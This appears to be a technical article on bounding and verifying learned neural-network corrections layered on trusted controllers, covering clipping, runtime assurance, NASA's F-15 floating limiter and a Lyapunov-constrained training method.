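# Bounded Learned Override Layers for Safety-Critical Control and Their Verification

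## What an override layer is and what it means to bound one

An override layer is a component added to an existing controller that can alter or replace its commands. In a learned override layer, a program trained on data, usually a neural network, computes the changes. Engineers have built or proposed such layers for aircraft, road vehicles, robots, power grids and data-centre cooling. A typical layer at first passes the controller's commands through unchanged, then later changes them in response to learned signals. Bounding the layer means limiting, by some means outside the learning, how far its output can depart from the controller's commands and what effect that departure can have on the machine.

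### Feedback and the trusted controller

A controller turns measurements into commands. FBSwiki's *Cruise control* describes a familiar example, a device that senses a car's speed, compares it with the desired speed, and accelerates or slows the car accordingly. Speed and position are part of the car's state, the set of quantities that describe it at a given moment. The throttle is an actuator, a part that turns a command into a physical effect. A hill or a headwind is a disturbance.

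The command changes the speed, and the new speed changes the next command. Engineers call this a closed loop. The loop is open if the driver holds the pedal in one place and ignores the speedometer. According to FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a summary of a control textbook's first chapter, a closed loop should be stable, meaning that bounded disturbances give bounded errors, and it should respond as the designer wants. Feedback helps a machine work despite things the designer did not know. In the cruise-control simulation, the car's mass varies by a factor of three, and the speed still reaches its target within about five seconds. But a badly designed loop can make a stable machine unstable, and in every loop some sensor noise affects the motion.

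That risk is a good reason to keep a controller that already works. A cruise controller of this kind can be written in one line, and an engineer can work out its behaviour by hand. It becomes the base controller when a learned layer is placed on top of it.

A hand-written controller relies on assumptions about the machine and its surroundings. *Residual Policy Learning* (Silver, Allen and colleagues, 2018) took a controller that pushed a block to a target almost perfectly in simulation, then cut the block's friction coefficient from 1.0 to 0.18. The success rate fell to about 45 per cent, most often because the robot pushed the block off the table. Adding a neural network that learned to correct the controller's commands raised the success rate to 100 per cent. In a harder task, the robot had to drag the block with a hook using noisy position readings. The controller alone succeeded about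 15 per cent of the time and the corrected controller about 80 per cent, while a network trained from scratch made no progress.

*Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control* (2018), a parallel work, divides the task in the same way. A conventional controller handles the motion it can control well, and a learned part handles friction and contact. However, the conventional controller's stability guarantee holds only if one neglects the learned part.

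### The general form

Engineers call the learned addition a correction, or residual. A bounded layer has the general form

u = u_base(x) + g(x) · clip(r(x))

where x is the state, u the command that reaches the actuators, u_base the base controller's command and r the correction that the network computes. The function clip cuts the correction off at a fixed limit. With a limit of 0.5, a network output of 0.3 passes unchanged and an output of 40 becomes 0.5. The trigger g lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the clipped correction gets through, so g = 0 leaves the base controller alone in charge. The layer's authority is the share of the actuator's range that it may command.

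Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, distinguish two kinds of clipping. Hard clamping cuts the output off at the limit, while smooth clamping uses a curve, such as tanh, that flattens out towards it. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?*, describe the form now common in robotics, where engineers freeze the base controller and multiply the network's output by a small constant, typically about 0.1. The constant limits the correction only because the network's output already lies in a fixed range. *Residual Off-Policy RL for Finetuning Behavior Cloning Policies* (2025) explains that a small correction keeps the robot close to behaviour that already works, especially in early trials.

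### What a zero start guarantees

Before training, Silver and colleagues set the last layer of their network to zero. The network then outputs zero in every state, so the combined controller equals the base controller. This removes the danger of connecting a randomly initialised network to a machine, but the guarantee holds only until the first training step changes the parameters.

Training an override can initially make performance worse than that of the base controller alone. In Silver and colleagues' experiments, performance dropped early in training, then recovered and surpassed the base controller's. They traced the drop to the critic, a second network that estimates how good each action is and so determines the direction of training. The critic's estimates were wrong at first, and training on them made an adequate controller worse. The researchers had anticipated this problem and trained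 the critic alone first, but performance still dropped.

Ma and colleagues examined the same weakness in 2026 and warned of "catastrophic performance collapse" if the critic's errors misguide the correction. Without recorded data from the base controller, training failed entirely on peg insertion, the hardest of their simulated tasks. To address this, they recorded 20,000 steps of the base controller running and trained the critic on those as well. Better training can shrink the early drop, but zero start does not restrict the parameters that training may reach, so the limits have to come from elsewhere.

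### Four things to bound

Designers can limit the size of the correction, its rate of change, the states the machine may reach, and the conditions under which the correction may act. A layer can have one of these limits without the others.

The size limit is the easiest to check, since it holds whatever the network computes. Helicopters with no learned components show both its benefit and its drawback. Berger, Mansur and colleagues (2024) explain in *Effects of Control System Augmentation Level on Pilot Workload and Effectiveness* that in most older designs the pilot commands the actuators' full range through a mechanical linkage, while the automatic system commands only about 10 per cent either way. A pilot can therefore overpower an automatic system that fails. But when the limited system in one of their simulated helicopters reached the end of its range, the aircraft went back to handling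 as if it had no such system. Six pilots flew scouting missions in a NASA simulator, and the configurations with full-authority control did better on every measure, including workload.

A rate limit caps how quickly the correction can grow. The conventional helicopter in the same experiment combines fast actuators confined to 10 per cent of the range with slow actuators that can use all of it. A fault in a slow actuator can move it through the full range, but the pilot has time to notice. The general formula has no rate limit. Clipping limits only the size of the correction, so a trigger that jumps from 0 to 1 still delivers the whole correction at once. A designer who wants a rate limit must apply it after the trigger, to the product g(x) · clip(r(x)).

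Limits on states concern the machine itself. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It satisfies the requirement at that instant because it has not hit anything, but no brake can stop it in time. The safe set therefore contains only states from which the controlled car will always satisfy the requirement. This makes it an invariant set, meaning that the system never leaves it once inside. Whether a state belongs to the set depends on the brakes and the controller, so nobody can work out a safe set for the correction alone.

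The trigger determines when the correction can act. Early in training, *Policy Decorator* (2024) applies the correction only with a set probability and otherwise uses the base controller's action unchanged. *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (2026) activates the correction when tracking errors persist. A mistaken trigger cannot push the correction past the clip limit, but it can apply the correction when it would do the most harm.

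### A drifting car

Suppose a car is cruising on a straight road when a faulty learned layer adds an unwanted acceleration of at most 0.5 m/s², about a twentieth of gravity. If no feedback opposes it, this acceleration can change the car's speed by 0.5 × 10 = 5 m/s and its position by ½ × 0.5 × 10² = 25 m in 10 seconds without ever exceeding the size limit.

Now let the base controller correct speed errors at 0.5 per second, so that an error of 1 m/s produces an opposing acceleration of 0.5 m/s². If e is the speed error and d the unwanted push, then

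de/dt = −0.5e + d, with |d| ≤ 0.5

The speed error grows until the base controller's correction balances the network's push, at 1 m/s. If the car starts with no error, its speed error never exceeds 1 m/s, however long the fault lasts and however the network varies its output within the limit. The position error has no such limit because the controller measures only speed. The car keeps running up to 1 m/s too fast, and after 10 seconds it is about 8 m ahead of where it should be.

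The standard fix, according to FBSwiki, is to add an integral term, which responds to the accumulated error and forces the error to zero in steady state. A proportional term responds to the present error and does not do this by itself. For the car, the accumulated speed error is the position offset. If the base controller also applies 0.05 m/s² of opposing acceleration for every metre of offset, the offset never exceeds 10 m. The table shows the effect of a steady push at the limit under several arrangements, starting from no error.

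| Arrangement | Speed error after 10 s | Position offset after 10 s | Position offset after 60 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size limit only, no feedback | 5 m/s | 25 m | 900 m |
| Size limit, and the push grows by at most 0.1 m/s² each second | 3.75 m/s | 14.6 m | 827 m |
| Size limit, and the push may act only for the first 2 s | 1 m/s | 9 m | 59 m |
| Size limit, base controller corrects speed | 1 m/s | 8 m | 58 m |
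| Size limit, base controller corrects speed and accumulated offset | 0.5 m/s | 6 m | 10 m |

The rate limit delays the drift but does not stop it. Only the last arrangement bounds the position, and that bound depends on both the base controller and the size limit.

The general property behind the speed bound is input-to-state stability, which *From Asymptotic to Designer-Assigned-Time Control* (2026), a review of stability notions, writes as

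‖x(t)‖ ≤ β(‖x₀‖, t) + γ(‖d‖∞)

The term β depends on the initial error and decays to zero over time, while γ depends only on the largest disturbance. For the car's speed error, β is the initial error multiplied by exp(−0.5t), and γ is twice the largest push. The position offset has no such bound as long as the base controller corrects only speed.

One can also work backwards and calculate how large a correction the base controller can absorb at each moment, as *Stability-aware Residual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robotic Manipulator Disturbance Compensation* (2026) does for a robot arm. In the car example, the base controller reduces an error of 3 m/s at 1.5 m/s², so the error still shrinks if the correction pushes the wrong way at 0.5 m/s². Near zero error, the base controller pushes back too little to offset a wrong correction, so the method turns off the correction within a chosen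 radius. The error then contracts into a fixed envelope "even if the policy fails arbitrarily".

All these figures assume that the base controller and the car behave as the equations describe. If an icy road halves the rate of correction to 0.25 per second, the speed error can reach 2 m/s. Hobbs and colleagues note that, in general, guarantees derived from a model are invalid when the real system deviates significantly from it.

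### Switching, filtering and shielding

The general formula puts an untrusted correction on top of a trusted controller. Runtime assurance reverses this arrangement. A trusted mechanism monitors an untrusted controller during operation and intervenes before the controller causes a violation. A monitor checks whether intervention is necessary, and in many designs a backup controller takes over when it is.

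Switching, which the Simplex architecture uses, replaces the whole command. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), for example, the software predicts the system's motion one step ahead and hands over to a backup controller if a safety-critical quantity would cross a threshold. Filtering changes the proposed command only as much as needed to keep the system in its safe set. It often uses a control barrier function, which limits how fast the system may approach the edge of that set. Shielding uses a model and a safety rule to block actions that could lead to a violation.

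Because these methods take the state into account, they can enforce limits that clipping cannot, provided their models and sensors are good enough. They also make the untrusted controller easier to upgrade. Hobbs and colleagues note that the assurance mechanism does not depend on how that controller works inside, so engineers need not verify the mechanism again each time they change the controller.

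### Verifying the component and verifying the loop

Verification establishes whether a system meets its requirements, as distinct from validation, which establishes whether it meets its users' needs. For the drifting car, the 0.5 m/s² limit is a requirement on a component, and a reviewer can check it by reading the clipping code. The 1 m/s limit on speed error is a requirement on the closed loop, so inspecting the network or the clipping code alone cannot establish that it is met. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) draws a similar distinction between open-loop verification, which checks a network's outputs for a range of inputs, and closed-loop verification, where the network might control a car that has to keep a safe distance over some period.

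The strongest evidence about a closed loop is a mathematical proof. Such a proof usually shows that if certain properties hold beforehand, others will hold afterwards, a form that Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) call assumption and guarantee in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*. The argument about the car's speed is a small proof of this kind. It covers every possible correction within the limit, but it no longer applies if the base controller stops working as assumed.

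In computer verification, a program covers all the cases. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, unroll the closed loop step by step and enclose both the network and the machine's dynamics between linear upper and lower bounds. Where the bounds are too loose, the program splits the problem into smaller pieces. The result is a region that contains the reachable set, which is every state the modelled system can get to. If the region includes no unsafe states, the model is safe. If it includes any, the result is inconclusive, because the region also contains states the modelled system can't reach.

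Their tool certified six of the eight benchmark problems whose requirements actually hold, including a cruise-control problem that took half a second. No tool in the comparison, including theirs, could certify a quadrotor with 12 state variables or a spacecraft docking in two dimensions. Akinwande and colleagues say that current solvers do not yet handle the network sizes and dynamics of real autonomy applications. Their certificates apply to models that advance in discrete time steps, so someone still has to show that the physical machine behaves like the model.

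Testing examines chosen cases and can include the real machine. How well the results predict real performance depends largely on how closely the test reproduces the control loop. In *Physical AI*, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) report a comparison of six versions of robot-control software. Scores from recorded data, where the software's actions have no effect on what happens next, correlated only weakly with success on real robots (0.31, where 1 is perfect correlation). Scores from a simulator matched to the robots' surroundings had a correlation of 0.92. Even so, in a space-debris project that Farrell and colleagues describe, physical tests exposed gaps in requirements that had appeared satisfactory in simulation.

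Operating experience includes conditions that nobody thought to test, but it accumulates slowly. Hobbs and colleagues report that commercial aviation applies stringent requirements to any failure more likely than about one in a billion flight hours. If failures occur at random at a constant rate, it takes about three billion hours without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below that figure. One of the longer robot trials that Gao and colleagues cite lasted 104 days across four deployments, or at most about 2,500 hours. The record is even harder to use for a layer that keeps learning in service, because the hours before an update were logged with a different controller.

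## NASA's F-15: a learned correction held by a moving limit

In 2006, NASA pilots at Edwards Air Force Base in California flew a modified F-15 fighter whose control system included three small neural networks that kept learning during flight. The networks had only 23 inputs in total. The project, called the Intelligent Flight Control System, required engineers to keep a learned correction within limits on a full-size aircraft with people aboard, and they published what went wrong as well as what worked.

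The project aimed to help pilots land damaged aircraft safely. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues (2006), pilots and engineers on the project, note in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* that some badly damaged aircraft have landed safely, usually flown by very skilled and very lucky pilots. They hoped adaptive control would reduce the need for such skill and luck. All the damage in the tests was simulated. According to NASA's project summary, software would hold a working control surface at a chosen position instead of disabling it.

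In the main test, the software froze the left stabilator, one of two moving tail surfaces that provide most of the aircraft's pitch and roll control. Pulling the stick then produced half the expected pitching and much unwanted roll. A second test made the aircraft less stable in pitch by changing the response of the canards, small surfaces ahead of the wing.

### The base controller and its correction

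The base controller started with a reference model, a pair of simple equations that turned stick movements into the pitch and roll rates of an aircraft that handles well. The next stage, dynamic inversion, used a simplified model of the F-15 in reverse to calculate the control surface positions that should produce the angular acceleration needed to follow those rates. Because the simplified model was inexact, a feedback term responded to the remaining error, much as in the cruise controller.

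A frozen stabilator makes the simplified model badly wrong, and the networks were there to make up the difference. There was one each for pitch, roll and yaw. Burken, Williams-Hayes and colleagues (2006), in *Adaptive Control Using Neural Network Augmentation for a Modified F-15 Aircraft*, place the correction just before the inversion. For pitch, the acceleration that enters the inversion is

q̇_c = U_q − U_ad

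where U_q is the base controller's command and U_ad the network's output. Each network multiplied its inputs (pilot commands, sensor readings, errors and a constant) by adjustable weights and added up the results.

Some of those inputs were the same errors that the feedback term used, so changing their weights had the same effect as changing the base controller's gain, which is how strongly it reacts to an error. Unlike the faulty layer in the drifting car, which could only push, the F-15's networks could also make the whole loop more or less sensitive, and a loop that is too sensitive oscillates.

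The learning rule updated every weight 80 times a second. For one weight w, it reads

change in w = −G · (E·b + L·|E|·w) · dt

where b is the input that the weight multiplies, E an error signal built from the present and accumulated tracking error, G the learning rate, L a damping constant and dt the time step. The first term moves the weight in the direction that should reduce the error. The second pulls it back towards zero. If b stays between −1 and 1, the pull is at least as strong as the push once the weight reaches 1/L, so the weight can grow no further. That ceiling comes from the algebra and may be far above what is safe to fly, so the engineers also put fixed limits on the weights.

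The engineers did not want the networks to learn from the small errors that occur in any healthy aircraft, so they put a dead zone on each learning input. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) describes how they flew moderately aggressive manoeuvres in a simulator with no failures and set each dead zone at 120 per cent of the errors they saw. If a manoeuvre produced an error of 10 units, only an error above 12 would change the corresponding weight. Inside the dead zone, the network still produced a correction, but its weights did not change.

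### One computer for the networks, four for the limits

The F-15 had no mechanical connection between the stick and the control surfaces, so its flight control computers had four channels, and one could fail without loss of control. The networks ran on a separate computer with no duplicate. This made the hardware and software simpler but added risk, according to *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (Larson, Burken and colleagues, 2009). *F-15 IFCS*, a set of slides by Bosworth, the project's chief engineer, lists the networks as Class B software, generated automatically from a block diagram, and the control laws as Class A software on the four-channel system. The engineers could change a learning rate or a weight limit by loading a new configuration file, without rebuilding the program.

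The network ran on a single computer, so one fault could produce any command. The engineers assumed the worst case was a hardover, in which the network's command moves rapidly to an extreme and stays there. They put the safety limits on the four-channel computers, where a fault in the network's computer could not affect them.

The first safeguard was a set of fixed limits on the aircraft's state, including its angle of attack, rotation rates, accelerations, speed and altitude. If any value went outside its limits, the flight computers disconnected the research system and switched back to the aircraft's conventional control laws. These were a separate backup controller, so switching to them removed both the dynamic inversion controller and the networks.

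This safeguard failed in simulation. When Larson and colleagues inserted a nose-up hardover, the monitor tripped at 6 g, six times the acceleration of gravity, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. When they inserted a hardover in roll, the sideways acceleration stayed below its limit and the monitor never tripped, yet they judged the response unacceptable. The pilots had asked that no disconnection change the acceleration from trimmed flight by more than 2 g vertically or 0.5 g sideways.

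A threshold on the aircraft's present state trips too late because the aircraft may already be moving too fast to recover. Lowering the threshold would not have helped much in pitch, because it still had to allow the 4 g turns in the test plan. A low fixed limit on the network's command would have stopped the hardover, but Bomben and colleagues needed to allow relatively large commands so that the networks could compensate for large failures. They therefore based the limit on how the command changes over time, which distinguishes a hardover from a useful correction.

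### The floating limiter

The idea came out of work at West Virginia University. Napolitano, Perhinschi and colleagues (2004), in *Addressing Control Research Issues Leading to Piloted Simulations*, began with a monitor that tracked the averages and standard deviations of 36 signals, 18 related to tracking errors and 18 to the networks. None proved redundant in simulation, since any of them could be the first to reveal a problem. The researchers still cut the list to six because the full monitor would have been too hard to validate, and accepted that some faults might take longer to detect.

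The floating limiter surrounds the network's command with a window. Inside the window, the command may change as fast as the actuators can follow. The window moves to keep the command at its centre, but only at a limited speed, the drift rate. The upper edge at each time step is

upper edge = min(s + Δ, previous upper edge + R · dt)

where s is the network's command, Δ the distance from the command to the edge, R the drift rate and dt the time step. The lower edge works the same way in the opposite direction. A slow change, such as the steady offset needed to balance an aircraft with a frozen stabilator, carries the window along with it. A sudden, sustained change runs into the edge.

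When the command reaches the edge of the window, the limiter holds it there, so the command can grow no faster than the window drifts. At the same moment, the flight computer signals the network to stop learning, and a persistence counter starts. The counter resets if the command comes back inside the window before the persistence time runs out. Otherwise, the flight computer reverts to conventional control.

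A command that grows more slowly than the window drifts would never reach the window's edge. Napolitano and colleagues therefore added a range limit, a fixed maximum and minimum outside the moving window. On the F-15, a command that crossed this limit immediately disconnected the research system.

The engineers wanted a tight window before a failure, when the network had little to correct, and a looser one afterwards. They gave the limiter three sets of drift rates: one before the failure, one for the three seconds after it and one for the rest of the test. The table shows the settings that Larson and colleagues list for pitch and roll. The drift rates are for a stabilator frozen at trim, its position for steady flight.

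| Setting | Pitch | Roll |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from command to window edge | 52 deg/s² | 200 deg/s² |
| Drift rate before the failure | 1 deg/s² per second | 1 deg/s² per second |
| Drift rate for 3 s after the failure | 50 deg/s² per second | 150 deg/s² per second |
| Drift rate after that | 90 deg/s² per second | 500 deg/s² per second |
| Persistence time | 0.10 s | 0.25 s |
| Range limit | 300 deg/s² | 775 deg/s² |

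Suppose the pitch command is near zero with no failure present, and then a fault drives it to 250 deg/s². The limiter passes 52 deg/s². The edge of the limiter's window barely moves in the next tenth of a second, and then the flight computer reverts to conventional control. If the aircraft follows the command exactly, its pitch rate changes by 52 × 0.1 = 5.2 degrees per second. Without the window, it would change by 25 degrees per second in the same time and keep changing. In the simulated hardover that had peaked at 10.5 g, the floating limiter held the aircraft to about 2.3 g.

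The settings also give weaker protection against some commands. Once the pitch window drifts at 90 deg/s² per second, a faulty command that grows just below that rate can go from zero to the range limit in 3.3 seconds without touching the window's edge. As with the drifting car, the rate limit only delays the fault. A rapid oscillation inside the window always passes unchanged. Larson and colleagues allowed this deliberately, reasoning that such a command never points in one direction long enough to cause trouble.

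The protection also restricted the pilots, who could pull the stick back no faster than the limiter drifted. They could still fly normal manoeuvres, such as a steadily tightening turn.

The engineers chose the limiter's drift rates according to the type and size of the failure, which they knew because the flight computers were simulating it. The networks did not need this information, but the limiter's settings depended on it, and it would not be available from an aircraft with real damage. Falling back to conventional control was also easier in the simulation than it would be after a real failure. In Napolitano and colleagues' design, the fallback also cancelled the simulated failure, so the pilot got a sound aircraft back. If a stabilator had really jammed, the conventional controller would have had to fly the damaged aircraft.

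### Injecting faults every half second

The engineers tuned the limiter in the simulator to meet the pilots' acceleration limits and a structural limit. Under the structural limit, a hardover must not load any monitored part of the airframe beyond 80 per cent of its design limit load, which is the highest load the designers allowed for in service. The remaining 20 per cent covered errors in the load model and uncertainty about the adaptive controller.

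To check this, they simulated three demanding manoeuvres: 360-degree rolls, 4 g turns and 3 g roll reversals. Each run had one hardover, inserted half a second later than in the run before, so a 20-second manoeuvre took 40 runs. If any run exceeded 80 per cent, they did not fly that condition unless the scripted stick movements seemed to be part of the cause. They then repeated the simulation with stick movements recorded from a pilot, and flew the condition only if the loads stayed within the limit.

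In one case the simulated aircraft had a severe canard failure and was flying level when the hardover occurred. It peaked at about 2.5 g with the limiter and 11 g without it. Without the limiter, the load on the forward fuselage rose above 200 per cent of the design limit. With the left stabilator frozen, the aircraft peaked at 2.5 g with the limiter and 8.5 g without it. In a few of the largest failures, the limiter also disconnected the research system unnecessarily, either within a few time steps of engagement or in the middle of the manoeuvre, when the scripted flying was the only disturbance.

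This is much better evidence than a single hardover in level flight, because the effect of a fault depends on what the aircraft is doing when it occurs. But the networks updated every 0.0125 seconds, so the runs covered only one in every 40 possible starting moments for the fault. They also tested only one kind of fault, and did not cover a faulty correction that stays inside the window.

The team had first hoped to monitor the structure directly. Bomben and colleagues report that they tried to run the loads model on board, but it needed more memory than the flight control processor had. They later concluded that it was also not accurate enough, since they had to keep adjusting it after flights. For the 2006 flights, they restricted testing to conditions with predicted loads below 70 per cent of the design limit. The measured loads mostly stayed below that figure, though aileron loads reached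 84 per cent a few times.

### What the pilots reported

Two pilots flew the F-15 in formation with an F-18, keeping the F-15's wingtip in line with the F-18's canopy. They rated the F-15's handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (excellent) to 10 (uncontrollable). A rating below 4 is satisfactory. The table gives their ratings for fine tracking, the part of the task that required holding an exact position. Pilot B rated pitch and roll separately when the networks were on.

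| Left stabilator | Pilot A, networks off | Pilot A, networks on | Pilot B, networks off | Pilot B, networks on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working normally | 2 | not rated | 2 | not rated |
| Frozen at trim | 5, later 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 pitch, 7 roll |
| Frozen 2° from trim | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 pitch, 7 roll |
| Frozen 4° from trim | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 pitch, 4 roll |

Bosworth and Williams-Hayes found no consistent improvement, although pitch response generally got better. With the stabilator frozen 2 degrees from trim, Pilot A said the aircraft felt less sluggish. Measurements supported this: the frequency at which the aircraft responded most strongly to the stick rose from 2.1 to nearly 3 radians per second. The unwanted roll from a pitch command also fell by about 30 per cent.

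Pilot B, however, ran into pilot-induced oscillation in roll, which happens when a pilot's corrections lag the aircraft's motion enough to amplify it instead of damping it. This can occur even when the pilot and the controller are each stable alone, because the oscillation arises from the closed loop they form together.

Results were just as mixed in a harder task, in which the pilots had to hold a gunsight on an F-18 turning at 3 g. With the stabilator frozen at trim, the networks improved Pilot A's rating for getting onto the target from 5 to 3, but his fine-tracking rating stayed at 4. With the stabilator frozen 2 degrees from trim, Pilot B's fine-tracking rating in pitch worsened from 2.5 to 6 with the networks on. The networks did better with the canard failure, which affected only pitch. Both pilots rated fine tracking in formation better with the networks on.

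The pilots were adapting too, which made the comparison difficult. Pilot A rated fine tracking at 5 on first flying with the frozen stabilator and at 3 on a later flight, with the networks off both times. Stick recordings showed that pilots had unconsciously begun to move the stick diagonally to get a pure pitching motion. That left less for the networks to improve. It also made the aircraft's pitch and roll movements vary together, so it was harder for the networks to match each error to the input that caused it. Bomben and colleagues suggested using guest pilots who had not practised on the smaller failures.

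### How the dead zones blocked the cure

Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the roll oscillation to particular weights. They recorded the weights at the end of a formation flight, fixed them in a linear model of the aircraft and changed them one at a time. The largest contributor was a weight in the pitch network that fed roll information into pitch. It reduced the pitching caused by roll commands, but it also distorted the roll response. Raising the magnitude of one weight in the roll network from 0.15 to its maximum of 0.50 restored a normal roll response in the model with no apparent drawback.

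The network never made that change in flight. Formation flying is mainly a pitch task, and the roll errors stayed inside the dead zone even while the pilot was oscillating. The dead zone was meant to keep the network from learning too much on a healthy aircraft, but it also prevented the network from learning the correction that the damaged aircraft needed. The floating limiter could not help, because it responds to commands that move too far in one direction.

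The first design used weight limits and large dead zones to restrain a network weight that tended to keep growing, and smaller dead zones would have brought the problem back. Burken, Hanson and colleagues (2009), in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, explain that one of the network's inputs was the output of the base controller's feedback term. The learning rule calculated its error signal from the same tracking error, so the two usually had the same sign. The weight therefore tended to grow in one direction, which raised the gain of the loop. Commands from the separate computer also took four or five time steps, or 50 to 62.5 milliseconds, to reach the flight computers. A delayed loop with a high gain oscillates, and the oscillation creates more error, which makes the weight grow faster.

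The redesigned networks left out the troublesome input. They also had one dead zone per axis instead of one per input, learned more slowly during aggressive manoeuvres, and let unused weights decay. In rolls from one bank angle to another with the stabilator frozen at trim, the largest roll-rate error was about 14 degrees per second without the networks and no better with the first design. The redesign halved it to 7. Average ratings for fine tracking in formation were 4 with no network, 5 with the first design and 3 with the redesign. Burken and colleagues caution that a definitive rating would need more data, but the tracking errors also improved with the redesign.

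### What the stability proof left open

The project had a mathematical proof of stability from the start. Larson and colleagues write that the proof "guarantees boundedness of the tracking error and network weights". Such proofs use a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that usually combines the tracking error with the distance of the weights from their ideal values. If this quantity falls whenever it is large, neither the error nor the distance can grow without limit.

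However, a response is bounded if it stays within any finite limit, so an aircraft that peaks at 10.5 g still has a bounded response. The engineers could show that they met the specific limits, the pilots' 2 g limit and the 80 per cent load limit, only by simulating this aircraft with its own actuators, delays and structure.

Bounded weights can still keep changing. Bosworth (2008), in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, reports a test with a larger canard failure in which the networks raised the phase margin, the extra lag that the loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable, from 17 to 46 degrees. But when the pilot repeated a test manoeuvre, the weights kept changing and one reached its limit. The aircraft followed its reference model more closely, but the loop's gain rose and its margin at high frequencies shrank. Bosworth warned that this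 could eventually set the airframe vibrating. The learning rule had no measurement of the margin, so it could respond to the loss only after oscillations had begun. Designers of later networks that start at zero still have to work out how much learning a stability proof allows.

A proof about a learning rule also assumes that the computer is carrying out that rule. If a failed processor sends a hardover command, that assumption is false and the proof no longer limits the output. The floating limiter did not need the assumption because it restricted the command regardless of what had produced it. The fault-injection simulations tested how the aircraft then responded. According to Bosworth's slides, the only safety disconnections in flight followed very aggressive pilot inputs, so the evidence for how the limiter would handle a real hardover comes from the simulations.

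## A neural correction that starts at zero and must keep a stability proof

The F-15's stability proof guaranteed that errors would stay finite, but not that they would be small. SCPO, a training method published in December 2025, is meant to provide a stronger guarantee. It starts from a base controller that already has a stability proof and adjusts every change to the network so that a weaker version of the proof still covers the combined controller. Its designers tested it on a curve-fitting problem and a small simulated machine.

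### Why only the last layer starts at zero

SCPO adds a learned correction to a frozen base controller, an arrangement that Silver and colleagues named residual policy learning. The learning algorithm treats the base controller as part of the machine and never needs its equations, so the base controller can be any program that turns states into commands.

Only the last layer's weights need to be zero for the correction to start at zero, because that layer multiplies the previous layer's outputs by its weights and adds the results. The earlier layers keep their random weights. Training changes each last-layer weight in proportion to the output it multiplies, so if the earlier layers also produced zeros, the last layer's weights would not change and learning would stall.

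The correction can move away from zero quickly. If the last layer receives 100 inputs, each equal to 1, and the first training step raises every weight by 0.01, the correction jumps from 0 to 1.

Robotics researchers still start corrections at zero, and their evidence is usually trials. Jiang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Compliant Policy*, trained a correction for a robot arm that tips over boxes and cubes. The correction could shift the arm's target position, while the base controller set its orientation and stiffness. In 40 trials under difficult conditions, such as a shove or a heavier object, the base controller succeeded 35 times and the corrected controller 40 times. At 95 per cent confidence, 40 successes out of 40 are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 7 per cent.

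### Using the base controller's own proof

SCPO assumes that the machine follows a known linear model and that the base controller can bring it to a target from some set of starting states. Engineers assign each time step a cost c that is positive everywhere except at the target. V(x) is the total remaining cost if the base controller runs alone from state x. Each step subtracts its cost from that total, so V decreases until the machine reaches the target and can serve as a Lyapunov function.

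The correction may slow this fall but may not stop it. In every state, the combined controller must satisfy

V(x⁺) ≤ V(x) − c(x, u) + a(x)

where x⁺ is the next state, u the combined command and a(x) an allowance smaller than the lowest possible cost at that distance from the target. With a zero correction and no allowance, the two sides are equal. If engineers set the allowance to half the lowest cost, V still falls by at least the other half at every step.

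The theorem requires this condition in every state from which the base controller can reach the target without breaking the machine's limits. The combined controller then keeps the machine within that set of states and settles it at the target. Starting the correction at zero helps because the controller then satisfies the condition before training.

Any nonzero correction at the target would push the machine away from it, so SCPO switches the correction off wherever V is below a small threshold. In that region only the base controller acts, and because it decreases V, the machine stays there.

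### How large a correction the proof allows

Take a machine with a single state x, its distance from a target at zero:

x⁺ = x + u, with base command u = −0.5x

The base controller halves the distance at every step. With V = x², the value falls from x² to 0.25x², a decrease of 0.75x². To keep half of that decrease, the new value must be no more than 0.625x². With a correction r, the condition is

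(0.5x + r)² ≤ 0.625x²

The next state must therefore lie within 0.79|x| of the target. The base controller alone would put it at 0.5x, so an outward correction may be at most about 0.29|x|. An inward correction may be as large as 1.29|x|, because it can move the state past the target by up to 0.79|x|.

The permitted outward push is 2.9 at a distance of 10, 0.29 at a distance of 1 and 0.0029 at a distance of 0.01, so it must fall to zero at the target. A fixed clip allows the same push at every distance. If the limit is 0.5 and a faulty network always pushes outward at the limit, the machine settles at x = 1, where the base controller's pull cancels the push. Like the drifting car's speed error, this error is bounded but permanent. Under the Lyapunov condition, each step reduces the distance to at most 79 per cent of its previous value, so going from 10 to 0.01 takes at most 30 steps, compared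 with 10 for the base controller alone.

The correction also reduces how much model error the controller can tolerate. Suppose the real machine drifts outward, so that x⁺ = 1.3x + u. The base controller alone still shrinks the distance to 80 per cent of its previous value at each step, but with the largest permitted outward correction the distance grows by 9 per cent per step, without limit. SCPO's proof assumes the model is exact, so it would not cover a change like the F-15's frozen stabilator.

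### Projecting each update

For any given set of weights, a computer can simulate the combined controller and measure the worst violation of the Lyapunov condition. The controller passes if this value is zero or less. The simulation does not show which way to change the weights to improve the value, so SCPO combines these evaluations with a smoothness bound, a limit on how fast the value can change as the weights change. Together, they define a region around the current weights in which every controller should pass.

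An ordinary training algorithm then proposes an update, and SCPO projects it onto the region, which means replacing it with the nearest point inside. Since training starts with a safe controller and projection keeps every update inside the region, every controller along the way is safe, provided that the region is right and the projection always has a solution.

The region depends heavily on the smoothness bound. Suppose the current result is −0.2 and it can change by at most 4 per unit of distance in the weights. A step of up to 0.05 is then safe, so SCPO would shorten a proposed step of 0.2 to 0.05. But SCPO estimates smoothness from samples, which can miss the steepest change. If the true rate is 8, the shortened step could bring the result to +0.2, which is a violation.

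Projection can also slow learning. It pulls back harmful proposals but does not search for better ones, which the SCPO paper identifies as the method's main limitation.
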